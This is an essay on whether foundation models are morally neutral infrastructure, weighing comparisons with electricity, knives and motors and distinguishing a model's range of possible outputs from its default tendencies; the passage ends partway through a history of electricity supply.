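# Are foundation models neutral infrastructure? The comparisons with electricity, language and general-purpose computers

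## Foundation models, and what it means to call a technology neutral

A foundation model is a large artificial-intelligence model, trained on broad data, that people can use for many tasks, such as translation, programming, legal drafting or conversation. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Because these models have so many uses, engineers, executives and commentators often compare them with older things that also have many uses, chiefly electricity, language, the printing press and the programmable computer. Some of them conclude that foundation models are morally neutral. They argue that nobody calls electricity good or bad, although it powers both operating theatres and the fences around prison camps, and that praise and blame for a foundation model likewise belong to the people who use it.

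The most prominent recent version of the comparison comes from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. At an infrastructure summit that the investment firm BlackRock held in Washington in March 2026, he described a future in which "intelligence is a utility like electricity or water" and people buy it from OpenAI on a meter and "use it for whatever they want to use it for" (Rev, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*). He was explaining a business in which model suppliers charge by the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model takes in and puts out. In the same talk, he said he wanted to make intelligence "too cheap to meter" (Fortune, 2026), which he described as an old energy-industry phrase that had not quite worked out.

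In September he told the G20's technology and trade ministers, meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, that for a country to refuse AI would be "approximately as bad of an idea" as refusing electricity was a hundred-odd years ago, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Tech Executives Sing Praises Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, told the same meeting that AI is infrastructure "just as it's water, roads, electricity, the internet", according to CNA's *Tech bosses press G20 to build data centres, but split on risk*. Infrastructure here means a shared resource that people value mainly as an input to many activities that others choose. Sitaraman's *AI as a Public Utility* (2026) uses this as one criterion for identifying the businesses that utility regulation has traditionally covered.

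Altman came closest to the idea of neutrality in an exchange with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, which Infobae's *Altman dijo que usar la IA “no es negociable”* (2026) reports in Spanish. Lutnick asked who would supply the context, meaning who would know what to ask of all this intelligence. Altman answered that this would not come from OpenAI and that he did not think it should. He said OpenAI would supply the engine, or the raw material, and users would decide what to ask, which problems to work on and what matters in a given society.

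None of this amounts to a claim that AI is morally neutral. Altman told the ministers that he was biased because he was defending his own business, and he warned that some things would go very wrong in cybersecurity unless people acted urgently. In March he had said that the rules for AI should come out of the democratic process, with the companies having "a real voice" about where great harm could come. But an argument for neutrality relies on this picture of a supplier that provides raw capability and lets customers decide what to use it for. Whether the picture fits OpenAI and its competitors depends first on what they supply.

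### How developers make a foundation model, and how people use one

In the March talk, Altman described training in lay terms. He said that a gigantic number of processors work through data for weeks or months and produce "really just a file of numbers" that a person can ask questions of. This is right as far as it goes, but how those numbers are set, and who influences them, also matters to whether the model is neutral.

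The first stage of training is pretraining. A developer gathers an enormous body of text, decides what to filter out, and runs a program that takes the model through the text token by token. At each point the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The program then adjusts the model's numbers, called weights, to slightly raise the probability *p* of the token that did come next. Formally, training lowers the average of −log *p* over the whole body of text. Nobody enters rules about what is true, polite or legal. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given an examination question, it may produce an answer or four more examination questions, because both often follow such a question in written text.

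Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers typically train it further on sample conversations of the kind they want. They also have people, or other models following written guidelines, compare answers, and they adjust the weights to make the preferred kind of answer more probable. For tasks such as programming, where a computer can check the result, the check can replace the comparison. Through this training, the model acquires dispositions, which are stable tendencies to respond in certain ways, such as hedging on medical questions or staying courteous with a rude user.

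Post-training shapes refusal, among other things. A model refuses when it declines a request it is able to carry out, so refusal differs from inability. A model with no Hittite in its training data is unable to translate a Hittite tablet, whereas one that declines to explain how to culture a pathogen may well have the explanation in its weights and might have produced it before post-training.

A business that builds a product on a model usually adds a system prompt, standing instructions placed before anything the user types. A bank's system prompt might limit the model to questions about accounts. Users often never see these instructions. At least two parties, the business and the user, therefore write the model's input, and a third, the developer, supplies the weights that process it.

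In the simplest use, the model returns some text and stops. A developer can also run it in a loop with tools. The model outputs a command, for instance to search the web or run a program, and ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the software stops it. A model running this way is an agent, meaning that it chooses and takes steps towards a goal. The person who set the goal may have approved every step or none of them.

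Finally, a model can reach its users in two ways. With a hosted model, such as Altman's metered utility, the weights stay on the company's computers, and the user sends text over a network and gets text back. The company can swap in a new version overnight, rewrite its own standing instructions to the model, keep records of what people ask, or close an account. With downloadable weights, anyone can copy the file and run it on their own hardware. They can write whatever system prompt they like and train the model further, even to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

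### Three claims inside the neutrality thesis

The neutrality thesis is the claim that technologies have no moral value of their own and that only their uses can be good or bad. Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* introduces it with the example of a knife, which someone may use to murder an innocent person or to peel an orange for a starving one. On this view, the knife itself is a mere instrument and not something to evaluate morally. The philosopher Joseph Pitt, whose 2014 paper on guns is the fullest defence of the thesis, states it more strongly, writing that technological artifacts "do not have, have embedded in them, or contain values". Moral neutrality differs from political even-handedness, since a model whose answers favoured no party could still be open to moral assessment, and so could its maker.

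Most philosophers of technology reject the neutrality thesis, but its failure would not show that foundation models are value-laden. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, reads the thesis as the claim that technological artifacts *cannot* embody moral values. A single possible artifact that embodied one would refute this claim, so critics can grant that many actual artifacts are neutral. If the thesis is false, we can no longer infer that foundation models are neutral just because they are technology. An argument for their neutrality would have to rely on their particular features.

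Whether a model is neutral may also depend on what counts as the artifact. Miller considers only material objects that people design to perform functions. Costa and Andrade (2024) extend the question to programs, and a file of weights is presumably an artifact in this wider sense. A hosted model is harder to classify because it also includes a system prompt, a data centre and staff who keep changing things. It looks more like what Heyndels, following an older usage, calls a sociotechnical system, a combination of hardware and people that does what people could not do unaided. The claim that the model is neutral may therefore be true of the file and false of the service, or the reverse.

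A more serious source of confusion is that people who call a technology neutral may mean any of three things:

1. The artifact contains no values.
2. Its design favours no outcome.
3. Its maker bears no responsibility for its uses.

These three claims are easy to confuse. In *Stop saying that AI is just a tool*, Elavsky (2025) reports hearing the slogan "AI is just a tool" along with the rider that what matters is how you use it. A listener may conclude that the tool is innocent, that it pushes nobody in any direction, and that its maker is not to blame. According to an essay on the site of the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the neutrality thesis "seems to absolve" inventors and engineers of the ill effects of what they create. It only seems to, because the three claims are logically separate, as the example of a kitchen knife shows.

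Suppose a knife contains no values. It is steel and wood, and its function is to cut, which is not in itself a moral end. (A sea dike is a harder case, because its function of keeping the sea out is hard to separate from the safety of the people behind it; Miller takes this contrast from the philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes.) The knife's design can still favour some outcomes. A long, pointed blade makes a fatal stabbing easier than a short, rounded one does, and if every household replaced the first with the second, fewer quarrels would presumably end in death. Elavsky makes a similar point about cars: seat belts save lives whether or not the driver is a good one. Conversely, a knife with a hateful motto engraved on the blade arguably does express a value, but it cuts just as a plain one does and need not make any outcome more likely.

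Every tool favours some results over others. A knife, for example, is better for slicing than for glueing. To be plausible, the claim about outcomes must therefore be that a technology's design favours neither morally better nor morally worse results across the uses people are likely to make of it.

Whether a technology is neutral does not settle whether its maker is responsible for how it is used. If a cutler sells a kitchen knife to a man who has just announced that he will stab his neighbour, one may blame the cutler while holding that the knife contains no values and that its design favours no particular use. Conversely, one may think that a pointed blade makes stabbings easier and still not blame its maker for a particular stabbing, because cooks need the point and the killer made his own decision. Responsibility depends on what the maker knew, could foresee and could have done about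 it, and these are not properties of the knife. Heyndels notes that developers can use the neutrality thesis to evade responsibility for bad consequences. If the reasoning about the cutler is sound, that evasion fails even when the technology is neutral.

### What an argument from analogy needs

The comparisons with electricity, language and computers are arguments from analogy. Such an argument moves from a familiar thing, the source, to a less familiar one, the target:

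1. The source has features A, B and C.
2. The target has A, B and C as well.
3. The source also has feature Q.
4. Therefore, probably, the target has Q.

Stated this simply, the pattern of argument justifies far too many conclusions. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that the other planets may well have inhabitants because they resemble the Earth: they orbit the sun, get their light from it, in several cases rotate on an axis, and in some cases have moons. These likenesses are real, but moons have no obvious bearing on whether anything lives on a planet. Adding a hundred likenesses of that sort would not help the argument, though finding air and water would.

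The philosopher of science Mary Hesse gave the standard account of what is missing. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966) she distinguished the similarities between source and target from the relations within each that connect one feature to another. An analogy has force only if, in the source, the shared features stand in the right relation to Q, which in her scientific cases is a causal relation. She called the features that source and target share the positive analogy, those known to differ the negative analogy, and those not yet known to be either the neutral analogy, a different sense of "neutral" from the one discussed here. A difference weakens an analogy when Q depends on the feature that differs. Electric current is a flow of charge and a model is a file of numbers, but this difference is no objection to the comparison until someone explains why it should matter.

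In the moral case, the downward relation is a reason rather than a cause. If an electricity company cannot be blamed for what its customers do, the reason must lie in electricity itself or in how the company supplies it. The comparison helps a model supplier only if the same reason applies to models. It therefore fails if electricity companies can be blamed for what their customers do, or if the features that models share with electricity are not the ones that excuse the electricity company.

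A comparison can therefore support one conclusion and be worthless for another. Altman used electricity in March to explain how customers will pay for AI, and in September to argue that countries can't do without it and that people will eventually stop talking about it because they expect it everywhere. He used other comparisons to make other points. In Chapel Hill he compared AI to fire, which destroyed cities until people worried enough to make it safe. In Washington he used the transistor, his favourite historical parallel for how a hard-won scientific principle becomes common knowledge. Even if he is right on all these points, they have no bearing on blame. Electricity and AI are both metered, but that similarity, like the moons in Reid's example, doesn't support the conclusion drawn from it.

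### Four properties of a neutral-looking instrument

When people treat an everyday object as a neutral instrument, they seem to base that judgment on four properties.

A technology is content-blind if it works the same way whatever it is used for and whoever uses it. Kitchen scales, for example, weigh sugar and rat poison with equal accuracy. Such a technology does not distinguish good users from bad ones, so there is no choice between them to criticise.

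User determination means that the user's input, not the maker's choices, fixes the content of the result. A blank notebook, for example, contains only what its owner writes in it. If the owner writes something libellous, the libel comes from the owner, because the stationer supplied only the paper.

A thing is inert if it does only what its user commands. A wheelbarrow, for example, stays where it is until someone pushes it. Everything an inert thing brings about can therefore be traced to a human command.

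A technology is separate from its maker when the maker does not shape what it does after delivery. A firm that sells a garden spade, for example, cannot change how the spade digs next spring. The firm may still be responsible for how it made the spade, but it cannot be faulted for failing to step in later, because it has no opportunity to do so.

A technology can have some of these four properties without the others. A central-heating thermostat is content-blind because it works the same way whoever is in the house, but it is not quite inert, since it switches the boiler on at five in the morning while everyone is asleep. A rental scooter goes nowhere by itself, but the company can still lower its top speed remotely. The properties also bear on different parts of the neutrality thesis. User determination matters most to whether the technology brings values of its own into the result. Separation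 from the maker has little bearing on that, but it matters a good deal to who could have prevented a harm.

Generality does not make a technology neutral. When Lutnick put his question about context to Altman in Chapel Hill, he asked him to imagine, in Infobae's account, that the smartest people in the world had moved into the neighbourhood and would work for you, if only you knew what to ask them. Altman himself had spoken in March of giving everybody access to "geniuses, as many as they need". Such geniuses could do nearly anything, but that would not make them neutral instruments, because they could also turn down a job, bring their own judgment to the work and start things that nobody told them to start.

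## The argument from generality, premise by premise

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of AI models liable for some of the worst things other people might do with them. The bill divided AI researchers, companies and politicians, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September (Kohler and Klaus, 2024). One opponent, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the online-course company Coursera, argued in Time that the bill regulated a general-purpose technology, when lawmakers should regulate what people build with it. His example was the electric motor, which can go into a blender, an electric car, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng argued that a law holding the motor's manufacturer liable for the bomb would be impossible to comply with, because the manufacturer cannot guarantee that nobody will build one.

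Ng was arguing about a statute, but people who call AI neutral draw a moral conclusion from much the same picture. Spelled out, their argument runs:

1. A foundation model can serve indefinitely many ends.
2. Its maker neither chooses those ends nor can foresee them.
3. A thing with no end of its own has no moral character of its own.
4. Therefore moral assessment, and responsibility for what happens, belong to the uses of the model and not to the model or its maker.

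Ng supplies premises 1 and 2. The best source for premise 3 is Pitt (2014), who denies in *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”* that artifacts can hold values at all. The bluntest statements of the conclusion are in opinion journalism. In July 2026 a writer for the conservative website Townhall compared AI to a camera, which is dangerous only if the person controlling it abuses what it captures. The writer claimed that AI "has no politics, no intentions, and no agenda", and that the only threat ever came from the people who might control it. Ng doesn't go that far. He wrote that the safety of a general-purpose technology depends "much more" on the application than on the technology, which implies that the technology still has some effect.

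The argument also has a gap between premise 1, which is only that a model can serve many ends, and premise 3, which concerns things with no end of their own. Closing the gap requires the assumption that anything that can serve indefinitely many ends has none of its own. The conclusion also combines two claims that need separate support, as in the case of the kitchen knife. Premise 3 is meant to exempt the model from moral assessment, and premise 2 is meant to exempt its maker from responsibility.

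### Many ends, or no end

Premise 1 is true, but it matters whether we apply it to AI technology or to its applications. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, submitted to a US Senate forum on AI, lists tutoring, copyediting, detecting disease and deciding whether to underwrite a loan among the things today's AI is good for. It then distinguishes the technology from its applications. Ng describes AI technology as a system that sits in a company's data centre, not yet available to any end-user, and is "essentially a piece of math". It becomes an application when engineers build it into software for a particular purpose, such as medical diagnosis.

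ChatGPT is hardly a motor by this test. It is a finished product that people use directly, and Ng seems to treat it as one, since he remarks that a company whose AI chats with 100 million users poses a much greater risk than a research project testing on 100. A defender can fairly reply that a finished product may also be general, as a pencil is, and this saves premise 1. But a blender manufacturer decides what the motor will be for and fits a lid before the cook uses it, whereas people can use a chat assistant without any such intermediary.

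The assumption that something with many purposes has no purpose of its own is much weaker. A car can take its driver to indefinitely many places, and it still has an airbag whose purpose is to keep the driver alive. In *Can technology embody values?*, Kroes and van de Poel (2014) argue that an artifact embodies a value if its designed properties can contribute to that value, and can do so because someone designed it for that value. A sandbank that happens to shelter a village doesn't embody safety, because nobody designed it. A dike so badly built that it could never hold back water doesn't either, because it lacks the capacity to protect anyone. In a later paper on AI, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises, van de Poel describes an embodied value as one that designers intended and that proper use of the system realises.

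This account doesn't require an artifact to have only one use. Suppose a developer who wants to prevent poisonings successfully trains a model to add a warning when people ask about drug doses. The model then embodies a concern for safety in Kroes and van de Poel's sense, even though it can also write sonnets. The defender might answer that the warning is like the airbag, a part with a purpose attached to a whole without one. But an airbag is a separate component, whereas post-training adjusts the same weights that produce the sonnets. The defender could instead claim that only the base model is neutral, which is consistent but doesn't defend the neutrality of the assistants most people use.

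Ng's own testimony relies on an end of this kind. In a rough calculation of the risk that AI wipes out humanity, he puts the chance of a leading system going rogue at less than one in a thousand. His reason is that today's advanced systems already "know" that people by default want them to obey laws and not create harm. That is a claim about the technology itself, before anyone has built it into an application. Nobody would call a motor safe on those grounds. If a tendency to respect the law counts in a model's favour, lacking it would count against the model, so the model itself can be assessed.

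### What a maker can foresee

Like Ng, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li stressed how little developers control. She objected to SB 1047 on the grounds that developers cannot "predict every possible use of their model", and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied publicly in *Dear Fei-Fei*. Li's claim is literally true, but a manufacturer can foresee some harms without predicting every use, as ladder makers do with falls.

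One can foresee a kind of use without foreseeing any particular instance of it. Ng's testimony lists bad medical advice, disinformation and the control of weapons as things a model might be used for, whatever its size. He offers this list to support his comparison between regulating large models and regulating high-horsepower motors. (SB 1047 did single out large models. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, it imposed duties only on developers using very large and costly amounts of computing power.) But the list shows that an outsider could write down the main misuses in advance. A developer with records of what its customers ask could presumably write a better one.

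The defender's stronger reply is that foresight is useless without control. Ng (2024), in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, points out that nobody knows how to build a model that others can't adapt to harmful uses. Retraining can remove the safeguards from downloadable weights, and even with hosted models users find jailbreaks, inputs worded to get answers the developer trained the model to withhold. A law that made the developer liable for every such misuse would be like a law that drove motor makers to build motors too small to be dangerous or useful.

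This is a good argument against demanding a guarantee, but it doesn't show that makers can do nothing, because a measure that sometimes fails may still prevent most of the harm. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, in OEB's *On Good and Evil* (2023), gives the examples of microwave ovens that stop when the door opens and proposed guns that only a verified user can fire. The maker of such a gun doesn't know who else might have picked it up, and doesn't need to. The legal duty is a separate matter, but it is morally odd to excuse makers who took no precautions on the grounds that no precaution would have prevented every harm.

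Scale also makes a model's uses easier to foresee. A developer can't tell whether a particular user will follow the model's advice to confront her landlord. But if a hundred million people use the model, the developer can estimate quite well what share of them will ask about landlords and what share will get that advice, just as an insurer can predict the number of house fires without knowing whose house will burn. So premise 2 is right about individual users' ends but wrong about patterns across many users, which are what the developer of a widely used model works with.

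### Where Pitt looks for values

But if a model really had no end of its own, would it follow that it had no moral character? Pitt thinks that no artifact has a moral character, because he defines a value as an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, by a person or a group, that motivates action. Only beings who make decisions can endorse something. A gun can't, so any values associated with it belong to the people who designed it, sold it or fired it.

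Pitt says he doesn't want to settle the question by definition, and *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts* (Costa and Andrade, 2024) distinguishes three further arguments he makes. One is that if artifacts embodied values, they would embody too many. Every artifact results from many decisions, each reflecting some value, and its users bring their own values. The football stadium at Pitt's university means prestige to the president, a step towards a career to a player, and an insult to the idea of a university to someone else. An F-16 fighter is a means of killing and also, to an admirer, a marvel of engineering. Pitt thinks it would be arbitrary to pick out one of these as *the* value in the artifact.

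People do value different things about the same object, but the argument doesn't show that every value has an equal claim. Miller observes that the university would have built something else if it hadn't cared about football, since a dozen dingy bleachers can't support all the same interpretations. Similarly, someone can admire an F-16's turning circle without supposing that an air force paid for it so that people would admire it. Kroes and van de Poel's account identifies the value that explains the design, and for many artifacts that explanation isn't arbitrary.

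In his second argument, Pitt challenges us to find the value in the object. If a planner built low bridges over a parkway to keep buses, and with them Black passengers, away from the beach, where in the bridge is the racism? Pitt says he sees bricks, stones and pavement, and asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh. Historians dispute whether Robert Moses, the planner in this story, intended this, but the philosophical point doesn't depend on it.

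Miller and Heyndels both answer that values can be found empirically, but they use different methods. On Miller's principle, an artifact embodies a value if it performs a function that carries that value, needs certain physical features to perform it well, and has those features for no other good reason. For example, the best explanation for the bars that divide a city bench is that they stop homeless people from lying down. Design documents can also help identify values. Miller cites the papers for a computer game meant to teach girls programming, in which autonomy and gender equity are stated aims.

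Heyndels thinks Miller's criticism of Pitt is too mild, because a determined defender will say that the documents and the reasons are separate from the physical object. He argues that an artifact is more than a physical object. We can't tell that a hammer is broken from even a complete description of its mass and shape unless we also know what hammers are for. Like values, functions have no colour or weight, but engineers can't describe their work without them. If we can establish a thing's function by ordinary research, as historians do with archives and anthropologists with totem poles, we can also establish whether that function serves or violates a moral value.

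Both methods apply to foundation models, with some difficulty. Nobody can read a value off the weights, just as nobody can read one off a brick. Miller's requirement that a feature have no other good reason is hard to apply to a single weight, which contributes to everything the model does, but easier to apply to a stage of training. If a developer runs a round of post-training only to make the model gentler with grieving users, the written guidelines for that round are a design document, and researchers can test whether the model became gentler.

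Heyndels's account also covers effects that nobody intended. He and Miller discuss a Hewlett-Packard camera that followed a white woman's face but not a Black man's. The camera can work against fairness even if no one wanted that result, and Heyndels adds that the designers' ignorance may be blameworthy. This matters for models because a developer adjusting billions of numbers by averages will produce some tendencies it never considered.

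Defenders of Pitt could take a more careful position. Johnson and Verdicchio (2024), in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, deny that values can be "in" code, because a string of ones and zeros and a social ideal are different sorts of thing. They discuss an experiment in which Lambrecht and Tucker placed an advertisement for science and engineering jobs, worded to be gender-neutral, on a social network. Fewer women than men saw it. The system ran an auction for each viewer, and young women cost more to reach because companies selling products prized them as an audience. The system therefore showed the job advertisement more often to men. The cause was the code together with the bidders and what they would pay, so inspecting the code for prejudice would have missed it.

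I think Johnson and Verdicchio are right that the explanation lies in the whole arrangement, but their view does little to excuse the developer. They count the strategic decisions of the platform's board, which led to the code, as part of that arrangement. Even if values belong to the people around the artifact rather than to the artifact itself, the developer is one of those people.

Finally, Pitt suspects that people who find values in machines want something to blame other than themselves, and he insists that machines don't make anyone do anything. Miller replies that people can also avoid blame by calling machines neutral, as arms dealers do when they say they merely provide neutral tools. He also thinks that machines do make people do things, or at least get them to, and gives the example of a workplace toilet seat built to be uncomfortable so that employees return to their desks sooner.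 An employee who stands up has chosen to, but has also done what the designer wanted. Pitt seems to assume that holding the designer responsible must make the employee less responsible, but nothing he says about values supports that.

### Floridi's two kinds of balance

Someone might give up Pitt's claim that artifacts contain no values and hold instead that the values in a general-purpose thing cancel out. Heyndels calls this a weak version of the neutrality thesis. He doubts that it makes sense to add and subtract values in this way, or that the sum would always be zero.

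In his essay, Floridi argues against nearly the same idea. He distinguishes a ball with no force acting on it from a ball that stays put because equal forces push it from opposite sides. (He calls these neutral and static equilibrium, which isn't quite how physicists use the terms.) He argues that technologies that look neutral are always like the second ball. Someone designed them for some uses rather than others, with particular people in mind, so moral forces are at work even when they aren't apparent. He calls such technologies "double-charged", and the two charges can be unequal. It takes some effort, for example, to hurt somebody with a child's blunt butter knife or to spread Nutella with a bayonet, though both are possible.

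We therefore learn very little from the fact that a thing can serve both good and evil. We also need to know how strongly its design favors each, which designers can partly control. Floridi judges that digital technologies, including AI, are double-charged, with the good force much stronger, at least when they are properly designed. He compares them to a Swiss Army knife. He gives no measurement to support this, and his claim depends heavily on the condition of proper design. Still, it is close to Ng's claim that the beneficial uses of AI vastly outnumber the harmful ones. Ng can attribute that imbalance to users alone, but if the design contributes to it, he is also crediting the technology itself.

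### Range and default

Floridi's forces are a metaphor, but we can describe the pull of a foundation model more exactly if we separate the model's range from its default. The range is everything that some input can make the model produce, and the default is what it tends to produce when the input leaves the matter open.

Write P(*y* | *x*, M) for the probability that model M gives output *y* when it receives input *x*. The range of M is then a set:

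R(M) = { *y* : P(*y* | *x*, M) ≥ *t* for at least one input *x* }

The threshold *t* is needed because a model gives every possible token some probability above zero, so without a threshold almost any text would be in the range of almost any model. Setting *t* to one half is enough. The default for an open request *q* is the probability distribution P(*y* | *q*, M) over the answers *y* that the model might give.

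Suppose two models, A and B, are asked "Should I leave my job?" Either model will argue for leaving or for staying if told which case to make, so both answers are in R(A) and in R(B). Suppose the two ranges are identical in every other respect too. But when 1,000 people ask the question without saying which answer they want, A urges 700 of them to leave and B urges 300, to use invented numbers.

| | Model A | Model B |
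|---|---|---|
| Can argue for leaving | yes | yes |
| Can argue for staying | yes | yes |
| Urges leaving, per 1,000 open requests | 700 | 300 |
| Urges staying, per 1,000 open requests | 300 | 700 |

If the same 1,000 people consulted A instead of B, 400 more of them would get advice to resign. At least 400 people would therefore get different advice because of which model they used. (If the models' answers are independent, the expected number is 580, made up of 490 people who hear "stay" from B and "leave" from A, and 90 who hear the reverse.) Comparing the two ranges would not reveal this difference, just as listing the faces a die can land on would not reveal whether it is loaded.

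Premise 1, that a model can serve indefinitely many ends, concerns the range of its possible uses, and so does Ng's evidence for it, the long list of things one can build. But whether a model has "no end of its own", as premise 3 requires, depends on what it does when nobody has given it an end. The argument from generality shows that a model can do many things and then wrongly draws a conclusion about which of them it tends to do. People don't notice this mistake with motors because they don't ask motors open questions.

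Premise 2 involves both the range of answers a model can give and its default. The maker doesn't choose which answer in the range a given user will ask for. But through its choice of data and its post-training, the maker influences how likely each answer is when the user hasn't asked for a particular one, whether or not it ever thought about people's jobs. Appealing to the base model doesn't avoid this, because a base model also has a default for every input it can receive.

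Splitting the answers 500 to 500 would not make a model neutral, because the developer would have chosen that split, and a coin toss is poor advice. The model might do better to ask about savings and dependants first, but that is also a default, and it might annoy a user who wanted a quick opinion. A lopsided default is not necessarily bad either. If most of those 1,000 people have miserable jobs and good prospects, A may be the better adviser. The example shows that there is a default to assess, but it does not settle which default is better.

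Klenk (2020) offers a theory of values in artifacts that fits this picture better than one based on designers' intentions. He argues that artifacts make certain actions more likely in given circumstances, and that they embody values because we have reason to value those properties. Which actions an artifact makes more likely depends both on the artifact and on things outside it, including its users. A default of 700 in 1,000 is a property of the model, but the number of people who then resign also depends on the users. Experiments are needed to establish how much real models differ in their defaults.

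### Can the user correct the slant?

A sensible defender will accept all this and argue more modestly that models' slants are small, visible to users and easy to override. A driver can still steer a car that pulls slightly to the left, and if it crashes we don't usually blame the manufacturer. If users are in the driver's position, they are responsible for the result.

A slant that is negligible for each user may still be large enough to concern the model's maker. Suppose a model's default on some question leans one way by one percentage point. For one user this is negligible, and it would be silly to say that the model had decided anything for her. But Ng's own comparison between 100 users and 100 million applies. If each of them asks the question once, the slant changes the answer for about one person in the small group and about a million in the large one. The defender can point out that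 newspaper columnists also have slants and reach many readers, but there are many columnists and they lean in different directions, while a single model leans the same way in every conversation it has on the question.

Visibility is a harder condition to meet. Someone who asks about her job sees one answer, or perhaps a few, which is too little to reveal a probability distribution. Even if she knew she was talking to either A or B, and thought them equally likely, reading "leave" would make her only 70 per cent sure that it was A. In reality she has no reason to suspect that there is an A or a B, and the answer just looks like advice about her job.

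Miller thinks that values in technology are often effective because people don't notice them. People stop noticing the glasses they wear, and most people who sit on a divided bench never wonder about the bars. Makers can also overlook the effects of their own technology. Ng told the Senate forum that for years YouTube tuned its recommendations to keep people watching, and that even its own employees were not broadly aware that this amplified hateful content. He sensibly concluded that the largest platforms should have to disclose more.

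Disclosure is the defender's best reply on this point. Heyndels observes that a value can be identifiable without being visible to everybody. A programmer may be able to tell from a social network's code whether it favours its owner's posts, even if a layman can't. Researchers could put the same open question to a model a thousand times and publish the results. That would help regulators and journalists, and it might help customers choose between suppliers. The Townhall writer trusts competition to punish companies that hand over user data too readily, and one could say the same of companies with slanted models. But customers can only leave a company over a slant they have heard of. The person thinking of resigning tonight has probably not read the study, which may describe a version of the model that the company has since replaced.

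Overriding a slant looks easy, because the range guarantees that it is possible. She can type "now give me the case for staying" and she will get it. How much this helps depends on how many people do it. If a fraction *r* of the 1,000 users override the default, and both models then follow their instructions equally well, the gap between A and B shrinks from 400 people to (1 − *r*) × 400. With nine users in ten overriding, 40 people are left. With one in ten, there are 360. (This assumes that those who override are typical of the rest. If they are mainly people who would have ignored the advice anyway, the correction is worth less than it looks.)

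A deeper difficulty with overriding is that the default matters most to the people least able to correct it. A user with a settled aim states it, so the default has little effect. Someone who asks an open question because she hasn't made up her mind doesn't know what she would be correcting the default towards. A driver can correct a car that pulls to the left because she can see the road, but this user is asking the model where the road is.

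For the repair to succeed, the users affected by a slant would have to know that it exists and which way it goes before they act on the answer. They would need a view of the matter that didn't come from the model, so that they could tell a slant from good advice. They would have to be able to change the result easily, which they may not be if a business has fixed the system prompt out of their sight. Nearly all of them would also have to do this in practice, so it would not be enough that an alert user could.

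Some users do meet these conditions. A programmer who works in Java but gets a sorting routine in Python sees the problem at once and asks for Java instead. A novelist who finds his villain too polite asks for a revision. When people know what they want and can check whether they have got it, the modest defence of neutrality is about as good for models as it is for cars.

The problem is worst when the person affected isn't a user. Suppose a letting agent pastes in forty applications for a flat and asks the model which applicants look most reliable. The agent may be content with the ranking and not want to override it. An applicant ranked thirty-eighth because of a slant in the model hasn't used the model or seen its output, and may never learn that it was involved.

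## Electricity as a model of neutral supply

Mains electricity has no slant for a user to correct. In most of Europe it reaches every house at about 230 volts and 50 cycles a second, and the power drawn depends on the appliance. A simple heater with resistance *R* on a supply of voltage *V* takes power *P* = *V*²/*R*, so a kettle element of 26 ohms draws about 2 kilowatts and a toaster element of 53 ohms about 1 kilowatt. Many power stations feed the same wires, so nobody can tell which of them supplied a particular kettle, and a kilowatt-hour does the same work whichever company sells it.

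An electricity company can't tell what its current is used for. The meter records how much energy a customer uses and when, but not whether it powers a hospital ventilator or an electric chair. Kshirsagar notes in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that American utilities knew a factory's total consumption but couldn't observe which of its production processes were most valuable. A very high bill may suggest that someone is growing cannabis under lamps, but that is a guess based on quantity, and the company keeps supplying power in the meantime.

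A generator supplies current whether or not its maker approves of the use, as the history of the electric chair shows. When New York State adopted electrocution in the late 1880s, George Westinghouse, whose company made alternating-current generators, strongly objected and refused to sell any for the purpose. An engineer allied with his rival Thomas Edison obtained second-hand ones, and in August 1890 the prison at Auburn used a Westinghouse machine to execute William Kemmler.

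### Current and the four properties

Electric current is about as content-blind as anything can be. User determination also holds, because current carries no content for the supplier to choose. By contrast, even the maker of a blank notebook chooses between ruled and squared paper. People can use a socket for an enormous range of things, and by default it does nothing until something is plugged in.

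Electricity does nothing without human direction, with one exception: live wires can shock people and bad wiring can set fire to houses without anyone commanding it. Early safety rules mostly addressed these dangers. Fire insurers in New York issued wiring rules in 1881, and a society of British engineers published its own in 1882. After a run of deaths from overhead lines later in the decade, New York City forced companies to put their wires underground. These rules governed cables and fittings regardless of what customers did with the light. Ng's advice to regulate applications and leave the general-purpose technology alone is therefore a poor description of how authorities treated electricity, though he could fairly reply that the rules didn't hold power companies responsible for what people did with a working lamp.

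Electricity is never separate from its maker, because a power company produces current as the customer uses it and can lower the voltage or disconnect a house at any time. If we still don't blame the company when a burglar plugs in a drill, it must be because the company's control is so coarse. It can change how much current the burglar gets, but any change affects his fridge as well as his drill. A company that could supply current for fridges and withhold it from burglars' drills would be in a different moral position, even if the current itself were unchanged. The supplier of a hosted model is much closer to that position, because it can retrain the model to answer one kind of question differently while leaving most other answers roughly the same.

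### The system around the current

Thomas Hughes's *Networks of Power* (1983) is a history of the generators, lines, companies and laws that brought electricity to its users between 1880 and 1930. It compares Berlin, Chicago and London, where engineers built very different systems from much the same technology. Just before the First World War, Greater London had 65 electrical utilities and ten different frequencies, largely because local authorities guarded their powers and Parliament let them. An appliance might no longer work if its owner moved a few streets away.

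In Chicago, Samuel Insull built a single large system and used prices to fill it. His problem was the load factor, the ratio of average demand to peak demand. A company must build enough plant for the busiest hour of the year, and the plant costs the same whether it runs all day or only in the evening. If each kilowatt of capacity costs *F* a year and the load factor is *L*, the capital cost of each kilowatt-hour sold is

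*c* = *F* / (8,760 × *L*)

because a year has 8,760 hours. Suppose *F* is $100, an invented figure. With a load factor of 10 per cent, which might result from selling mainly to people who light their homes in the evening, every kilowatt-hour carries 11.4 cents of capital cost. At 50 per cent it carries 2.3 cents. Insull therefore courted customers who used power at other times or for longer, notably street railways, and gave them low rates.

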